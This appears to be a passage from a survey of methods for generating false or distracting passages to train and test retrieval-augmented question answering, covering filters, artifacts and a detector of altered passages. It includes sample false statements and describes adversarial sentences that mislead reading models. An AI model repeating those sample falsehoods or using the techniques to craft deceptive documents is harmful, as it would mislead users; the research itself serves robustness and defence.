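Köksal and colleagues wanted models to rely on the passage, so they trained them to give the passage's answer, "Judy Blume", even though it was false. After this training, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters reached an average F1 of 65.7 on six other datasets, compared with 62.4 after training on the original TriviaQA. Training on true documents that PaLM 2-L had written in the same way gave 63.6, so part of the gain did not come from the passages being false.

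To train resistance instead, a researcher would use the true answer as the target. But questions that PaLM 2-L got wrong are likely to be hard for other models too. If the reader model hasn't learned that Shirley Conran wrote *Lace*, it can't reject the biography of Blume from memory, so the training example would also need a true passage.

### Starting from a real passage about something else

Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, leave the passage alone and change the question. Their method has three steps, which they call retrieve, generate and filter:

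1. Put a question to a retrieval system that returns several Wikipedia passages and marks a possible answer in each. Keep the passages whose marked answer differs from the correct one.
2. For each passage, have a T5 model write 15 new questions to which the marked answer would be correct.
3. Discard a new question unless at least five of six question-answering models give the expected answer. From the rest, keep the one whose wording is closest to the original question.

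In one example, the question is who captains the Richmond Football Club, an Australian football team, and the reference answer is Trent Cotchin. The search also returns passages about Jeff Hogg, who captained the team in 1994, and Steve Morris, who captained the reserve team. The T5 model then writes questions about the team in 1994 and about the reserve team.

The new question matches its passage, so the finished example contains no false passage. Such examples teach a model that a small change in a question can change the answer. Paranjape and colleagues doubled the size of the Natural Questions training set with them. Exact match rose from 35.9 to 42.9 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, but fell slightly on Natural Questions, from 70.9 to 70.2. Questions written for randomly chosen passages lowered the BioASQ score to 32.6, so choosing related passages mattered.

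The first step can also supply misleading passages with little extra work. A researcher could pair the original question with the passage about Jeff Hogg, which is true, fluent and written by people, but points to the wrong captain. Paranjape and colleagues don't use their passages this way, but doing so would train the reader on a common error in real searches, where the system finds the right club in the wrong year.

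### Changing one fact about an invented person

With all of these methods, the model may have already learned the true answer, which affects how it responds to the false one. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoid this by using fictional people, companies, buildings and events from NeoQA, an existing dataset. Each has a list of attributes, such as a person's date of birth or a company's headquarters, and the researchers change only one of them.

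How Schuster and colleagues change a value depends on the attribute. A program shifts numbers and dates by up to 20% or by a fixed amount. For attributes with few options, such as marital status, the new value comes from a list that a language model proposed and a person checked. When a value has to fit the rest of the description, as a profession has to fit a person's age and education, Qwen2.5-72B writes alternatives for each case. They never change a person's name, gender or spouse, because the name identifies the person and the other two affect too many other facts.

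The researchers created up to four alternatives for each value. One researcher checked every alternative by hand and removed cases such as a child with a spouse. They also removed names that have a Wikipedia article. This left 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions, which they present as tables instead of prose so that writing style can't influence the model.

Schuster and colleagues built these pairs to find out which sources models rely on. For example, they attributed one table to a government agency and the other to a social media user. Training on such pairs could teach a model to weigh sources or report a disagreement. But like Basmov and colleagues' invented subjects, the pairs would do little to teach a model to use its own knowledge to resist false documents. The tables also look nothing like the web pages a search returns.

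### Misleading without a false answer

A passage can mislead without asserting a wrong answer to the question. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of such passages, with a prompt for each that contained a few examples:

- A related-topic passage discusses something close to the question but doesn't answer it. For a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, it gives his son's.
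- A hypothetical passage describes a situation in which the answer would be different. For a question about the traditional gift for a fifth wedding anniversary, it describes couples in ancient Rome going on a hunting trip.
- A negated passage mentions a wrong answer and denies it, often as "a common misconception".
- A modal passage gives a wrong answer as a possibility, such as a theory of how workers may have built the pyramids.

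A careful reader wouldn't take the answer from any of these passages, but a model that looks for the most likely name near the question's words might. The passages therefore train a different skill from those with false answers. The model must work out what the text asserts, whether or not it knows the facts.

The generator doesn't always produce the kind of passage requested. For a question about which film features the song "On the Road Again", the correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. Claude's modal passage should have presented another film as a possibility, but it calls the song's connection to *Smokey and the Bandit II* "just a popular misconception", which makes it a negated passage. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, although it also had a passage with the correct answer.

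A negated passage about the poem "Roses are red" has the opposite fault. It was supposed to contain only denials, and it does deny that Shakespeare, Byron or Chaucer wrote the poem. But it also falsely states that the earliest verses of this type came from medieval French poetry, particularly the works of Pierre de Ronsard, who lived in the sixteenth century. That statement misled Llama-3.1-8B, which named Ronsard instead of Edmund Spenser, the reference answer.

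Amiraz and colleagues also look for misleading passages in Wikipedia. Besides an ordinary search, they subtract the answer's vector from the question's vector, which should find text close to the question but far from its answer. They then score every passage p for its effect on a given model. The model sees the question q and the passage, with instructions to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The score is

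DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

A score near 0 means that the model almost certainly declines to answer, and a score near 1 means that it almost certainly answers. The score doesn't indicate what the answer would be, but none of these passages contains the correct one.

For training, Amiraz and colleagues took 800 questions from Natural Questions and gave each five passages. Half of the examples contain one relevant passage and the four most distracting passages that any method retrieved or generated. The other half contain the five most distracting passages and no relevant one. The target is always the correct answer, so in the second half the model has to produce an answer that isn't in any of the passages.

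The training helped most on questions without a relevant passage. On such questions from Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 32.0% correctly, compared with 21.0% after training on ordinary search results. When a relevant passage was present, it did slightly worse, at 59.8% against 62.4%. It also did worse overall on test questions with ordinary search results, at 51.8% against 54.9%. The training examples contain no plain search results, and in half of them relying on the documents can't lead to the right answer, so it is unsurprising if the model relies somewhat less on good documents. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the generated passages from that of the retrieved ones.

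### The same question under each method

The table applies these methods to the question of who created Victoria's Secret. The first passage is real model output, from Hong and colleagues, and the rest are invented examples. Several use Leslie Wexner, who bought the company in 1982 and whom people might mistake for its founder.

| Method | Passage | Is the passage false? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | "The company was founded in 1977 by John Thompson and his wife, Gaye Thompson" | yes |
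| Added contradiction | The original sentence about Roy Raymond stays. A new paragraph begins: "Roy Raymond had no part in founding Victoria's Secret." | yes, in the new paragraph |
| Chosen answer | "Patrick Denham opened the first Victoria's Secret after ten years in the textile trade. The company's official history names him as its founder." | yes |
| The model's own mistake | "Leslie Wexner founded Victoria's Secret and made it the largest lingerie retailer in America." | yes |
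| Retrieved passage | "Leslie Wexner bought Victoria's Secret in 1982." | no |
| Related topic | "Leslie Wexner opened his first clothing shop, The Limited, in 1963." | no |
| Hypothetical | "If Leslie Wexner had founded Victoria's Secret, its first shop would probably have been in Ohio." | no |
| Negation | "Many people wrongly believe that Leslie Wexner founded Victoria's Secret." | no |
| Modal | "Leslie Wexner may have founded Victoria's Secret." | it suggests something false |

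Schuster and colleagues' method has no row because it can't be used on a real company. It would need an invented retailer and two tables that differ only in the founder's name.

### Control and coherence

Researchers have the most control when they choose the wrong answer themselves. They can pick one that is of the same type as the true answer, as well known, or similar to it, and they know which answer a misled reader will give. In MacNoise, the generating model chooses the wrong answer, while in Köksal and colleagues' method nobody chooses one. Unplanned errors can, however, be more natural than those picked from a list.

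Rewriting also loses the main advantage of a swap, which is that the true and false passages differ only in the answer. When GPT-4 rewrote the Victoria's Secret passage, it also removed the exact founding date, added a motive and dropped the unfinished sentence at the end.

A rewritten passage has an advantage in coherence because it keeps real material. The John Thompson passage contains only one invented family and takes most of its other details from Wikipedia. A passage written from scratch for an arbitrary answer needs invented evidence, so almost every sentence may be false. A reader that knows anything about French history has several chances to reject the passage about Néma, but it has to know who founded the company to reject the one about John Thompson.

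A model trained on passages full of invented evidence can learn to rely on general signs that something is wrong, but detecting a single false name among true details requires specific knowledge or a comparison with other passages. Real documents can contain either kind of error, so a training set probably needs both.

### Diversity

A single prompt tends to produce the same type of error repeatedly, with different names. Amiraz and colleagues get more variety by writing a separate prompt for each type of passage. For each question, they then select the passages that most distract a particular model. Researchers can also train the generator against the model that reads its passages, rewarding the generator for passages that still mislead that model as training continues.

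Random sampling lets a model write different passages from the same prompt. Hong and colleagues set the randomness to zero, so the same passage and prompt should give nearly the same result each time. Köksal and colleagues set it to 0.7 and drew 24 samples, but kept only the one whose answer had the best support in its document. Selecting for support favours clear, explicit passages, whereas many real documents that mislead people are vague or support the wrong answer only indirectly.

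### Cost

The price of a passage depends mostly on the model and on how many attempts fail. When Hong and colleagues built MacNoise, 1,000 output tokens (words or parts of words) cost $0.002 with GPT-3.5-turbo and $0.06 with GPT-4. For 50,000 questions with five false passages each, at about 150 tokens per passage, the output alone would have cost about $75 with GPT-3.5-turbo and $2,250 with GPT-4, so they used GPT-4 only for the smaller test set. Even with the cheaper model, they used only the first 20 retrieved passages per question.

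Prices have since fallen to about 0.3 cents per usable example for *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, so human work is now the larger expense. Schuster and colleagues needed a person to read every alternative value, which would be hard to do for 100,000 full passages.

Rewriting also takes more work as the number of retrieved passages grows, because every passage that gives the true answer may need to be falsified. Writing from scratch requires only one new false passage per question, which the researcher can add to the true ones. But the true passages still outnumber it unless the researcher removes some of them or writes more false ones.

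### Refusals and disclaimers

A chat model trained to be honest may refuse to write a false passage or add a warning that it is untrue. Researchers seldom report how often this happens, so the methods are hard to compare on this point. Hong and colleagues present the task as fiction, which probably makes refusal less likely, although they don't give this as their reason.

Other methods avoid refusals because they never ask the model for a lie. Köksal and colleagues ask for a correct answer and keep the wrong ones. Paranjape and colleagues ask for a question that fits a true passage, and Schuster and colleagues ask for another profession for a person who doesn't exist. Kim uses a gap-filling model, which isn't a chat model and can't refuse.

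A partial refusal may do more harm than an outright one because it is harder to notice. If the generator writes that John Thompson founded Victoria's Secret and then calls this a popular myth, the passage is no longer false. Training a model on it with the label "false" would teach the model to distrust an accurate correction. This can easily happen, as in Claude's passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II*, which was supposed to express doubt about a claim but denied it twice.

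The behaviour of a commercial model can also change during a project. After Hong and colleagues finished the passages for Natural Questions, they found that OpenAI's models no longer responded in quite the same way, so for TriviaQA they added three good examples from the earlier set to the prompt to keep the quality consistent. Researchers who use the published prompt today will therefore get different passages, and may get different refusals.

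## How are generated passages checked before training?

A passage labeled "false" is normally meant to support the intended wrong answer and not the true one. The generator may have failed on either count, for example by adding a disclaimer, so researchers test passages before training on them.

### Four kinds of wrong label

The table shows four defects that a passage with the label "false" can have. The passages are invented.

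| Defect | Passage | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| It still supports the true answer | "John Thompson ran Victoria's Secret, which Roy Raymond had founded in 1977." | a search for the true answer |
| It supports no answer | "The founder of Victoria's Secret opened the first shop in San Francisco." | a check for the intended wrong answer |
| It gives an alias of the true answer | "Roy Larson Raymond founded Victoria's Secret." | a list of aliases |
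| It is accidentally correct | "Matt Garman runs Amazon Web Services" (the reference answer is still Andy Jassy) | an up-to-date source |

How much harm a flawed passage does depends on what the model is being trained to do. If the model is learning to resist false passages, a true passage does the same harm as an unnoticed disclaimer, while a passage that supports no answer is mostly wasted. A passage that supports no answer does more harm when the model is learning to follow the passage, because the target answer isn't in the text and the model learns to make answers up.

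Hong and colleagues give an idea of how common such defects are. Of the 146 passages GPT-4 rewrote, 91.8% passed on "answer validity," so about 12 failed. They don't define the term, but every passage still answered its question, so the 12 probably still supported the original answer. Swapped passages all passed, as expected, because a program replaces every mention of the answer. Because the sample is small, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 14%, and it may be higher for the training passages from GPT-3.5-turbo.

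Single sentences seem easier to falsify. *Encyclo-K* (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite true statements as false ones. Reviewers read 200 of these and found them all false, although the recorded reason for the error was wrong in five.

### Searching for the answers by name

The simplest check is a text search. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) had Gemini-3-Flash write three passages for each question about a news event: one true, one false and one without the answer. A program checks that the false passage contains the planted false answer and not the true one, and passages that fail are regenerated. They point out that a passage can contain an answer without supporting it, or imply an answer without naming it.

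The search therefore wrongly accepts some passages and wrongly rejects others. It accepts "Many people wrongly believe that John Thompson founded Victoria's Secret" because the sentence contains the planted name and not the true one. It rejects "John Thompson, not Roy Raymond, founded Victoria's Secret", although Hong and colleagues' prompt explicitly allows such denials.

Aliases are also a problem, because a search for "Roy Raymond" doesn't find "Roy Larson Raymond". Xie and colleagues exclude any new answer that exactly matches one PopQA accepts, so they catch only the aliases PopQA lists. A longer list catches more, but short aliases cause false alarms, since a search for "Raymond" would also match his wife's name.

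### Checking what the passage supports

Xie and colleagues check each generated passage with DeBERTa-V2, an entailment model that classifies whether a text supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. They turn each new answer into a claim, such as "Néma is the capital of Kingdom of France", and keep the passage only if the model classifies it as supporting the claim.

To test the model, the researchers labeled 200 examples by hand and found that it was right on 99% of them, with about two mistakes. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many bad passages get through. If 16 of the 200 examples were defective and both mistakes were among them, the model would have missed one defective example in eight.

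To fit its label, a passage must contradict the original answer as well as support the wrong one. Xie and colleagues looked at 50 cases where a model kept its original answer despite a contradicting passage. They attributed 34 of these to an ambiguous passage, a question about common sense or a question that gave away its answer. One passage calls *The Fly* a romance film but adds that it blends in "elements of science fiction and horror", which is the original answer. Another says that snow is black but that its crystals reflect all colours, "resulting in a white appearance". A passage about EuroBasket 1953 includes a made-up cycling competition but still describes a basketball tournament.

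All three passages state the wrong answer, so they passed the check. Running the entailment model again with the true answer as the claim might have caught them. The 34 cases don't give a defect rate for the whole dataset, because Xie and colleagues chose the 50 from passages that had failed to change a model's answer.

Entailment checking can't detect an accidentally correct passage. The passage about Matt Garman passes both tests because it supports the intended answer and doesn't support the reference answer.

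### Round-trip answering

In round-trip answering, a question-answering model receives the question and the passage, and researchers keep the example only if the model gives the intended answer. Paranjape and colleagues required five of six models to agree, which removed only about 5% of their examples. In hand-checked samples of 100, 30% of the examples were faulty before filtering and 25% afterwards.

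If 3,000 of 10,000 examples are faulty and the filter removes 500, at least 2,500 of the faulty examples remain, or five in six. The filter probably misses so many because the six models made many of the same mistakes. They had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values.

Training on these examples still improved results on biomedical questions, so a training set can be useful even if it contains errors. But Paranjape and colleagues' passages were real, and a typical fault was a question that didn't fit its passage, so their result doesn't show how harmful it is to label true passages as false. For two of their test sets, they removed incorrect examples by hand instead of relying on the filter.

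Deliberately false passages are harder to check, because the answering model may ignore the passage and give the true answer it learned in training. A good passage then fails the check.

### Does the model hold the original belief?

A passage can contradict a model's belief only if the model has one, so Xie and colleagues also check the model that will read the passage. They show it only the explanation it gave when it answered from memory, then ask the question again. If the answer changes, they drop the question.

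ChatGPT, for example, answered that an NBA game could not be completed within the span of the Six-Day War, because a game takes around two hours. It changed its answer when it was given this explanation.

The table shows how many PopQA questions remained after each step for two of the eight models.

| Step | ChatGPT | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 14,267 | 14,267 |
| The model gives an answer in the required form | 12,435 | 14,219 |
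| Its explanation supports its answer | 9,359 | 9,177 |
| It gives the same answer after reading the explanation | 8,920 | 7,624 |
| The contradicting passage supports the new answer | 7,949 | 3,787 |

The consistency check removed about 5% of the remaining questions for ChatGPT and 17% for Vicuna-33B. The last step removed 11% for ChatGPT and 50% for Vicuna-33B, although ChatGPT wrote the contradicting passages for both models. Xie and colleagues attribute the different totals to the models' different outputs. A filter's rejection rate for one model is therefore a poor guide to its rate for another.

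Consistency is a fairly weak test of belief, since the model's answer only has to match its own explanation. Resistance training also requires the belief to be true, which consistency doesn't show. Lai and Huang ask each question once without a passage and count it as known if the answer is correct. This takes little compute, but it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Asking each question in several wordings would help expose those guesses.

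### Language models as judges

Researchers can also use a general-purpose language model to check the passages. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, GPT-4o checked examples it had written itself and approved 95.5% of the true-or-false examples and 97.9% of the others. These high rates could mean that the passages were good or that the check was too loose. A model may also be bad at detecting its own mistakes.

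A judge's own knowledge can also interfere, because the judge has to approve false passages that contradict that knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models as graders. Each model graded whether an answer matched a reference answer, and the researchers sometimes replaced the reference with a false one. Half of the answers matched, so guessing would score 50%.

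On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the false reference was a random answer of the same type. It often rejected answers that matched the reference. With plausible false references, it scored 77.1%. Detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem.

These models graded short answers rather than passages, so the results may not carry over to filtering passages. If they do, a judge like GPT-4o will discard many good false passages, especially those with far-fetched answers.

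It is less clear whether newer models have the same weakness. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge when it disagreed with human graders. The paper suggests that stronger models may be worse, but it bases this on GPT-5.2's results on tasks other than grading that involve conflicting text. Lee and colleagues tested grading directly, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of their four datasets when given random or plausible false references. Their direct test is the better evidence for now, and it suggests that the choice of judge matters a great deal.

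### Human review

People can check the passages or supply the labels themselves. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), GPT-5 wrote conflicting evidence, but the correct labels came from the original datasets or human annotators. The researchers took the most care in checking the steps most likely to corrupt a label.

Human review can be unreliable too. Gokul and colleagues gave two expert annotators 140 of their generated cases: 50 documents that contradict themselves, 50 pairs of documents that contradict each other, and 40 of the three-document cases. The annotators agreed 74% of the time. They recognised 84 of the 100 contradictions in the first two groups. Gokul and colleagues reread the other 16 and decided that they were contradictions too.

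The annotators found a contradiction in 101 of the 140 cases, or 72%. Two people who each answered "yes" at random 72% of the time would agree in about 60% of cases (0.72² + 0.28²), so the 74% agreement rate is only about 14 percentage points above chance. Every case was supposed to contain a contradiction, so an annotator who always answered "yes" would have got a perfect score. Including unaltered documents as controls would have shown whether the annotators could distinguish them from altered ones.

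Asking annotators more than one question also helps. In the human audit for *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), some passages contained the intended change but didn't clearly reverse the verdict on the claim. An annotator who checked only for the change would have approved them.

### What a filter achieves

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 passages and 8% are defective, which is close to the rate in Hong and colleagues' sample. A checker passes 95% of the good passages and 10% of the bad ones:

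- Of 9,200 good passages, 8,740 pass.
- Of 800 bad passages, 80 pass.

This leaves 8,820 passages, of which 0.9% are defective. In general, if d is the share of defective passages before filtering, and the checker passes a share g of the good ones and b of the bad ones, the share of defective passages afterwards is

d·b / (d·b + (1 − d)·g).

The result depends mostly on b. If five in six bad passages get through, as in Paranjape and colleagues' data, 7.1% of the remaining passages are defective, and the filter barely helps. A second checker with the same pass rates would cut the 80 bad passages to 8, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's. They are unlikely to be independent if the second checker is another session of the same model.

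### Which good passages are lost

The filter in this example also discards 460 good passages, and these are unlikely to be a random sample. A checker favours passages that state their answer plainly, as does Köksal and colleagues' choice of the best-supported document. The passage about Néma, which passed Xie and colleagues' filter, begins by saying that Néma is "indeed the capital" and ends with "there is no doubt" about it. A passage that only hinted at Néma, or reported that historians disagreed, would have been more likely to fail.

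The overall pass rate can hide this effect. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,200 good passages support their answer only indirectly, and the checker passes 600 of these and 8,140 of the other 8,200. It still passes 95% of the good passages, but the share of indirect ones falls from 10.9% to 6.9%. Real documents are often vague, so the checker has removed some of the most useful training material.

Gokul and colleagues' results suggest how uneven the losses could be. When Claude 3 Sonnet reasoned step by step and reported a contradiction, it was right 95.1% of the time, but it found only 56.6% of the contradictions. It found 83% of those between two documents and about 45% of those within a single document. Most of the models they tested also noticed contradictions of a document's main point more often than contradictions of a minor detail. Keeping only the cases that Claude flagged would make the labels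 very accurate, but the dataset would lose more than half of the documents that contradict themselves.

Researchers can recover some good passages by reading the ones the checker rejects. In the example of 10,000 passages, the checker rejects 1,180, of which 460 (39%) are good.

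## What gives a synthetic passage away?

A false passage can pass all of these checks and still look manufactured, because the filters test what a passage supports, and hardly any of them test whether it resembles the true passages beside it. An artifact is a feature that the production method leaves in a passage and that is unrelated to whether the content is true. If artifacts occur mainly in the false passages, a model can rely on them instead of judging the claims.

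### Traces of a name swap

The most obvious artifact of entity substitution is mismatched context, which Hong and colleagues found in more than a quarter of the swapped passages they checked. This cue has some use because careless writers also contradict themselves, but carefully written false pages don't have it.

A swap can also stand out because the new name is improbable. Language models learn how likely each word is, given the words around it, and a name picked at random is usually very unlikely. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the program replaced Gorsuch, presumably the US Supreme Court judge, with Perez Hilton, a celebrity blogger. The new name would look odd there even if nothing else in the passage contradicted it. Their reader, FiD, is built on T5, which was trained to fill gaps in text, so it should be good at detecting a name that doesn't belong.

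Surprise is a poor guide to whether a name is correct. Few people would expect Canada's southernmost point to be Middle Island in Lake Erie, but it is. "Leslie Wexner founded Victoria's Secret" is false but unsurprising, because his name often appears near the company's. A model that rejects unlikely names would therefore tend to accept the mistakes people really make.

### Traces of the generating model

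A rewritten passage may be too predictable throughout, unlike a swapped passage, which may contain one very unlikely name. Hong and colleagues set GPT-4's randomness to zero, so it chose the most likely next word at nearly every step. People choose unlikely words more often, and some detectors of machine-written text rely on this difference.

The generating model also has a recognisable style. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) compared news articles on features such as pronouns, quotation marks, hedging words and average word length. These features varied far more with whether ChatGPT or a person wrote the article than with whether it was true. More than 40 differed significantly between ChatGPT's false articles and people's true ones, but only about a dozen differed between people's false and true articles.

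Simple prompts leave cruder traces too, such as the same formatting in every article. To avoid them, Su, Zhuo and colleagues gave ChatGPT the title and description of a real fake-news article, asked for a new article in a fixed format, and used a program to extract the text. Similarity to human-written fake news, measured with MAUVE, a score of how alike two collections of text are, rose from at most 3.1% with a simple prompt to about 72%.

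Length can give a passage away even when the average is about right. In *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) found that the lengths of human-written articles varied widely, while those of ChatGPT's articles clustered around certain values. It is unclear which were longer, because Su, Cardie and Nakov found ChatGPT's false articles shorter than human-written ones, but Su, Zhuo and colleagues, using the same collection, list them as longer. A classifier could use a difference in either direction.

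In a RAG system, length may be even more revealing. True passages retrieved from Wikipedia are usually blocks of 100 words. GPT-4's version of the Victoria's Secret passage has about 140, so a classifier could flag it by counting words.

Cutting an article into blocks also leaves headings, fragments and other remnants that have no part in the argument. Three of the four original passages that Hong and colleagues print begin by repeating the article's title as a heading, and GPT-4 dropped the heading from two of them. The fourth, about the geography of Canada, begins mid-sentence with "will likely cause significant changes to the environment". GPT-4 turned this into a complete opening sentence about Canada's environment. It also gave the other three passages a proper ending, although the originals break off.

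Some of the rewritten passages are also missing full stops. The one about Joe Spano reads "television and film Some of his notable appearances", and the one about the Buffalo Bills has similar gaps. These may be printing errors, but the originals beside them have normal punctuation. If the gaps are in the dataset, they are an artifact that occurred even though the prompt asked for correct full stops.

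Generated passages can also be too direct. GPT-4 ended its passage about the Buffalo Bills with a sentence that almost repeats the question and gives 2020 as the answer. In the original Wikipedia passage, a reader has to work out the answer from details of the 1995 season, and the last sentence is about a playoff win. GPT-4 was given the question before it wrote its passage, but Wikipedia's writers were not.

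Directness is also a clue across the dataset as a whole. Hong and colleagues altered only passages that contained the correct answer, and their prompt requires each altered passage to still give an answer. About half of the retrieved passages never contained an answer to alter, and all of these are labeled "original". A model can therefore learn that a passage without an answer is safe, which doesn't help it judge a passage with one.

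### Position and repeated answers

The position of misleading text can matter as much as its wording. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a misleading sentence to the end of Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD, a set of reading questions. One question asks which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph names John Elway, and the added sentence reads "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." With that sentence added, a reading comprehension model called BiDAF changed its answer from Elway to Dean.

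A program wrote each sentence by changing some words in the question and combining the result with a made-up answer. It used one fixed answer for each of 26 answer types, so "Jeff Dean" recurred whenever the answer was a person. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar of the test sentences. For training, Jia and Liang added the program's uncorrected sentences to the original data.

They also made a second version of the test, with the sentence at the beginning of the paragraph and different made-up answers, such as "Charles Babbage" for people. The table gives F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer.

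| Test | Trained on original data | Trained with misleading sentences added |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Sentence at the end, usual answers | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Sentence at the beginning, new answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training raised the model's F1 by 35.6 points on the usual test but by only 4.9 on the modified one. Jia and Liang suggest that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual made-up answers. The modified test changed both the position of the added sentence and the made-up answers, so the experiment doesn't show which shortcut mattered more. Bad grammar was probably not the main cue, since the model trained on uncorrected sentences and still did well on corrected ones.

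Similarly, a model in a RAG system that reads the whole retrieved list at once could learn to ignore the last passage if a researcher always put the false one there. Drawing the false answers from a small set would add a second shortcut, because the model could learn to recognize those answers.

### When authorship stands in for truth

Style is especially misleading when a language model writes all the false passages and people write all the true ones. Suppose a test set has 500 passages of each kind, and a classifier labels passages "false" if they seem machine-written and "true" otherwise. If it identifies 95% of each kind correctly, it labels 475 true passages and 475 false ones correctly. It scores 95% on truth without assessing whether any passage is true.

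If a model writes the 500 true passages and people write the 500 false ones, the same classifier rejects 475 of the true passages and accepts 475 of the false ones, so it is right about 50 of 1,000 passages, or 5%. On an equal mix of true and false passages from both models and people, it would score 50%, the same as guessing.

Su, Cardie and Nakov found nearly this pattern in real classifiers. Using celebrity news, they had ChatGPT write false articles and paraphrase true ones. They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model often used for classification, on different combinations of articles. The table gives its accuracy in percent on each kind of article.

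| Training articles | True, by people | True, by ChatGPT | False, by people | False, by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false, all by people | 83.7 | 79.9 | 77.9 | 85.4 |
| True by people; false by people, with a third by ChatGPT | 77.3 | 21.5 | 80.4 | 99.6 |
| True by people; false by ChatGPT | 97.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 99.8 |
| True by ChatGPT; false by people | 29.0 | 94.7 | 92.2 | 4.4 |

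The third row has the same pairing as the example. The classifier's average accuracy was 98.7% on the kinds of article it had trained on and 16.0% on the other two. The fourth row has the opposite pairing, and the errors are reversed too. The classifier accepted nearly all of ChatGPT's false articles and rejected most of the true articles written by people.

In the second row, two thirds of the false training articles came from people, and the classifier could still recognise false articles written by people. But it now rejected almost four fifths of the true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. Adding some real errors to a set of generated passages is therefore unlikely to prevent the shortcut if all the true passages come from people.

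Su, Cardie and Nakov argue that the classifiers also learned something about truth. A classifier that relied only on authorship and caught 99.8% of ChatGPT's false articles should have accepted almost none of its true ones, but the classifier in the third row accepted 19.8%. Another possible explanation is that the true articles looked less machine-written than the false ones, because they were paraphrases and may have kept some of the human wording.

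People may not notice the features that these classifiers use. Su, Zhuo and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on true articles by people and false articles by both people and ChatGPT. It correctly flagged 99.9% of ChatGPT's false articles but accepted only 24.2% of ChatGPT's paraphrases of true articles. Yet two of the researchers gave paraphrases and originals almost the same average credibility score, 4.5 and 4.6 out of 5.

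Su, Zhuo and colleagues also tested a simpler classifier after removing the features that differed between false articles written by people and those written by ChatGPT. It then detected fewer of ChatGPT's false articles (86.5% instead of 95.8%) and more of those written by people (53.9% instead of 47.3%), so it had evidently been relying to some extent on authorship.

### Hong and colleagues' discriminator

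A news classifier only has to output a label. The system that Hong and colleagues trained also has to answer a question, so it has a reason to learn more than who wrote a passage. It works in four steps:

1. The system puts the question in front of each of the M retrieved passages and encodes each pair separately with T5's encoder.
2. The discriminator, a network with a single layer, takes the encoding of one passage and gives the probability that the passage is altered.
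3. The system joins all the encodings into one array, H. This has the dimensions M × T × E, where T is the maximum number of tokens per passage (200) and E is the number of values per token (768).
4. The decoder reads H and writes the answer.

The discriminator affects the answer through the encoder, which it shares with the decoder. The encoder has to represent altered and original passages differently for the discriminator to tell them apart, and the decoder can then give the altered ones less weight. In the Perez Hilton example, the ordinary reader's decoder focused on his name, while the decoder trained with the discriminator focused on Gorsuch.

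Training minimises L = L_qa + L_bce + L_contra. If y is the correct answer, p_dec is the probability that the decoder gives it, and p_m is the discriminator's probability that passage m is altered, the three losses are:

L_qa = −log p_dec(y | H)

L_bce = −(1/M) Σ [t_m · log p_m + (1 − t_m) · log(1 − p_m)]

L_contra = −log [Σ_altered exp(p_m) / Σ_all exp(p_m)]

t_m is 1 for an altered passage and 0 for an original one. The sum in L_bce runs over all M passages. In L_contra, the upper sum covers only the altered passages and the lower sum covers all of them.

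The third loss, L_contra, matters most when altered passages are rare. Suppose one of 20 passages is altered and the discriminator gives every passage a probability of 0.1. These probabilities don't distinguish the altered passage from the rest, but L_bce is only 0.22 because 0.1 is nearly right for the other 19. L_contra is 3.00, and it falls to 2.26 if the probability for the altered passage rises to 0.9. Adding L_contra therefore trains the discriminator more strongly to separate altered passages from unaltered ones.

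The third loss made little difference. Averaged over the three alteration rates, the discriminator's F1 (here the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 77.3 without it and 77.2 with it. The system's exact match on the questions rose from 43.0 to 44.3, a difference of only about three questions in a sample of 256. Most of the improvement over the ordinary reader, which scored 38.2, came from adding the discriminator with L_bce alone.

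### How well it detects altered passages

The next table compares the discriminator with GPT-3.5, which was prompted with one worked example to identify the altered passages in a list of five. Precision is the share of flagged passages that are altered, and recall is the share of altered passages that are flagged. All figures are percentages for samples in which about 15% of the passages are altered.

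| Test passages | Discriminator: precision | Discriminator: recall | GPT-3.5: precision | GPT-3.5: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, swapped | 93.6 | 61.3 | 20.1 | 49.1 |
| Natural Questions, generated | 97.6 | 63.4 | 17.7 | 50.9 |
| TriviaQA, swapped | 80.4 | 57.8 | 16.9 | 48.3 |
| TriviaQA, generated | 94.3 | 41.7 | 14.9 | 51.5 |

On generated passages from Natural Questions, the discriminator's precision stayed between 96% and 98% and its recall between 63% and 69% at all three alteration rates. At the lowest rate, it caught 121 of 191 altered passages, with three false alarms.

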